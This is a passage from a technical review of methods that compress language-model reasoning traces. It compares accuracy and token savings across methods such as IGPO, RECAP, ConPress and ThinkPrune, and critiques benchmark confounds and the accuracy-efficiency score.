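| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 84.7%, 2,488 tokens | 82.3%, 1,347 tokens | RECAP: 87.4%, 1,513 tokens |

For Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary GRPO produced the whole gain in accuracy, and TokenProbe only made the responses shorter. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO produced 27.6 of the 29.6 points gained. However, GRPO made the distilled model less accurate. It also shortened that model's traces by almost half, probably because the training limit of 8,192 tokens acted as a cap. RECAP improved the distilled model's accuracy with slightly longer traces than GRPO's, so its advantage on that model can't be due to brevity.

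Li and colleagues don't report a run without a length term, but DeepScaleR-1.5B is a rough substitute. It was trained with further reinforcement learning from the same distilled model that IGPO improved by 8.4 points. Hou and colleagues tested it on a slightly different set of benchmarks, where it scored 8.9 points higher than the distilled model. On MATH-500 and AIME 2024, it was also 2 to 3 points more accurate than the IGPO version, although it wrote much longer traces. Further training could therefore account for IGPO's entire gain in accuracy.

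Deng and colleagues come close to testing brevity without reinforcement learning. They noticed that models write less about each question when a prompt contains several. Even adding "1+1=?" after the real question shortened the reasoning by 43% in one model and 49% in another. Their method, ConPress, puts three questions in a prompt, keeps only correct solutions, and trains the model to write those shorter solutions when a prompt contains only one question.

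ConPress cut token use in three models by between 34% and 49% on average, with little change in average accuracy (−0.6, 0.0 and −0.2 points). Training on the shortest correct responses to single questions hardly changed length in two of the models, and changed accuracy by −0.1 to +0.6 points.

Putting several test questions in one prompt lowered accuracy much more, by about 30 points. Most of that loss may have nothing to do with shorter reasoning. When Deng and colleagues collected their training data, they could extract answers to only about 71% of the questions they had combined, and 85% of those answers were correct. Together, these rates give an accuracy of 60%, almost exactly the accuracy in the test.

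Token limits during evaluation can also make shorter reasoning appear to improve accuracy. Zeng and colleagues stopped responses at 8,192 tokens. The original Qwen3-8B averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME 2025 and scored 33.3%, whereas *Making Slow Thinking Faster* reported 76.9% for the same model and test. Some of TokenProbe's gains therefore probably come from finishing within the limit. A fair comparison would give both models enough tokens to finish and also report their accuracy under the limit.

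### What a shorter trace can leave out

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly before a final check, and the check raises its accuracy to 95%. In a typical set of 20 traces, the check corrects one answer, confirms 18 that were already right, and misses one error. A study could accurately report that 95% of these checks did not change the answer, but removing all of them would double the error rate from 5% to 10%.

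Small benchmarks can easily miss a small drop in accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an experiment needs about 430 separate problems for each version of the model. An AIME benchmark has 30. Researchers often have the model answer each problem many times, which reduces the randomness in its results but doesn't add new problems.

A length penalty can remove such a check even though it improves accuracy. Suppose traces with the check are one standard deviation longer than average and traces without it are one standard deviation shorter. Under Li and colleagues' reward, the average reward is 0.95 × 0.89 = 0.85 with the check and 0.90 × 0.96 = 0.86 without it. Training would therefore favour skipping the check, which doubles the error rate. If trace length also varied for other reasons, so that the two groups were each only half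 a standard deviation from the average, the average reward would be slightly higher with the check, and training would favour keeping it.

Step-level credit doesn't necessarily solve this. RECAP gives no responsibility to a check like *s4* in the pens trace. Steps with no path to the answer, which Zhou and colleagues call dead ends, made up 5–6% of steps after RECAP training, compared with 20–25% after GRPO. Many of these dead ends were probably abandoned attempts, but a check that found no error could also count as one.

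Zeng and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to train models on compressed traces. In one example, an early "Wait" led the model to notice that it had misread the question, while a much later one led it to revisit a settled step and used 700 tokens. Their score distinguished the two, but they report that useful corrections can also score low. Deleting those corrections left gaps in the reasoning, and training on the compressed traces failed.

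Shorter responses can also leave out intermediate quantities. During RECAP training, correct responses became 24% shorter and contained 25% fewer equations, while the number of tokens per equation hardly changed, so the model was leaving out calculations rather than writing them more concisely. This is harmless if the model can reliably do the missing arithmetic without writing it down, but it may not be able to on a slightly harder problem.

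Shortening the reasoning doesn't always remove the useful part. Hou and colleagues give the example of someone who walks four miles every third day and wants to walk as little as possible in February. Starting on the 1st gives ten walks, or 40 miles, while starting on the 2nd gives nine, or 36. Under a 2,000-token limit, the original model used 453 tokens to understand the question and answered 40. The model trained with a cap used 166 tokens to understand it, and used the tokens it saved to find the better starting day.

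A model can safely skip less text on hard problems. In DeepSeek-R1's correct traces, Zhai and colleagues found that the first correct forced answer came after an average of 1.6 steps on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 19.0 on the hardest. Deng and colleagues found that when ConPress shortened R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reasoning, 60% of the tokens saved on MATH-500 came from text after the first correct answer, while 93% of those saved on AIME 2025 came from text before it, when the model was still looking for a solution.

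The next table compares the effects on MATH-500 and AIME, which is harder. The AIME results are for the 2024 exam for ThinkPrune and the 2025 exam for the other methods.

| Method and model | MATH-500 tokens saved | Change in accuracy | AIME tokens saved | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune, QwQ-32B | 50% | −1.3 | 45% | −6.3 |
| ThinkPrune, DeepScaleR-1.5B | 39% | −1.6 | 44% | −3.8 |
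| ConPress, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60% | +0.4 | 34% | −2.4 |
| ConPress, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45% | +0.8 | 18% | −0.4 |
| IGPO, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74% | +1.1 | 53% | +5.5 |

Accuracy held up less well on AIME, except with IGPO, even though most of the models saved a smaller share of their tokens there. QwQ-32B's loss of 6.3 points is about two problems out of 30, so the individual differences are uncertain, but they point in the same direction. IGPO's gain is less informative because it includes the benefit of 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning on a model previously trained only by imitation.

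### Combining accuracy and length in one score

Researchers often rank these methods by a single number, the accuracy-efficiency score (AES). If the original model has accuracy *A_b* and average length *L_b*, and the trained model has accuracy *A* and length *L*, then

AES = 1 − *L*/*L_b* + *w* × (*A*/*A_b* − 1)

The weight *w* is 3 if accuracy rises and 5 if it falls. The original model scores 0. On AIME 2025, IGPO reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's average length from 11,140 to 5,275 tokens, which adds 0.53. Accuracy rose from 37.1% to 42.6%, a relative gain of 14.8%, which adds 3 × 0.148 = 0.44 and brings the total to 0.97.

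Relative gains favour models that start from low accuracy. An increase of 5.5 points from 37.1% scores 0.44, but the same increase from 90% would score 0.18. This also gives hard benchmarks more influence when researchers average the scores.

The ranking of methods can depend on how AES weights accuracy and length. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues report an average AES of 1.11 for IGPO and 1.10 for *ATTNPO*, which uses attention to supervise steps. IGPO was more accurate, while *ATTNPO* produced shorter outputs. When the scores are recalculated from the published results with less weight on accuracy, *ATTNPO* ranks ahead of IGPO.

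| Weight on accuracy gains | IGPO | *ATTNPO* | Whole-trace penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 0.99 |

*ATTNPO* leads whenever the weight is below about 2.6. The right weight depends on how much a correct answer is worth compared with the tokens it takes, so the results don't show that it should be 3.

A model can also get a positive score despite a serious loss of accuracy. If its accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, it makes twice as many errors, and its score drops by 5 × 0.111 = 0.56. If it also saves 60% of its tokens, its AES is 0.04, so it ranks above the original model. In the final-check example, dropping the check doubles the number of wrong answers whether it saves 20% or 30% of tokens, but the score falls in the first case and rises in the second.
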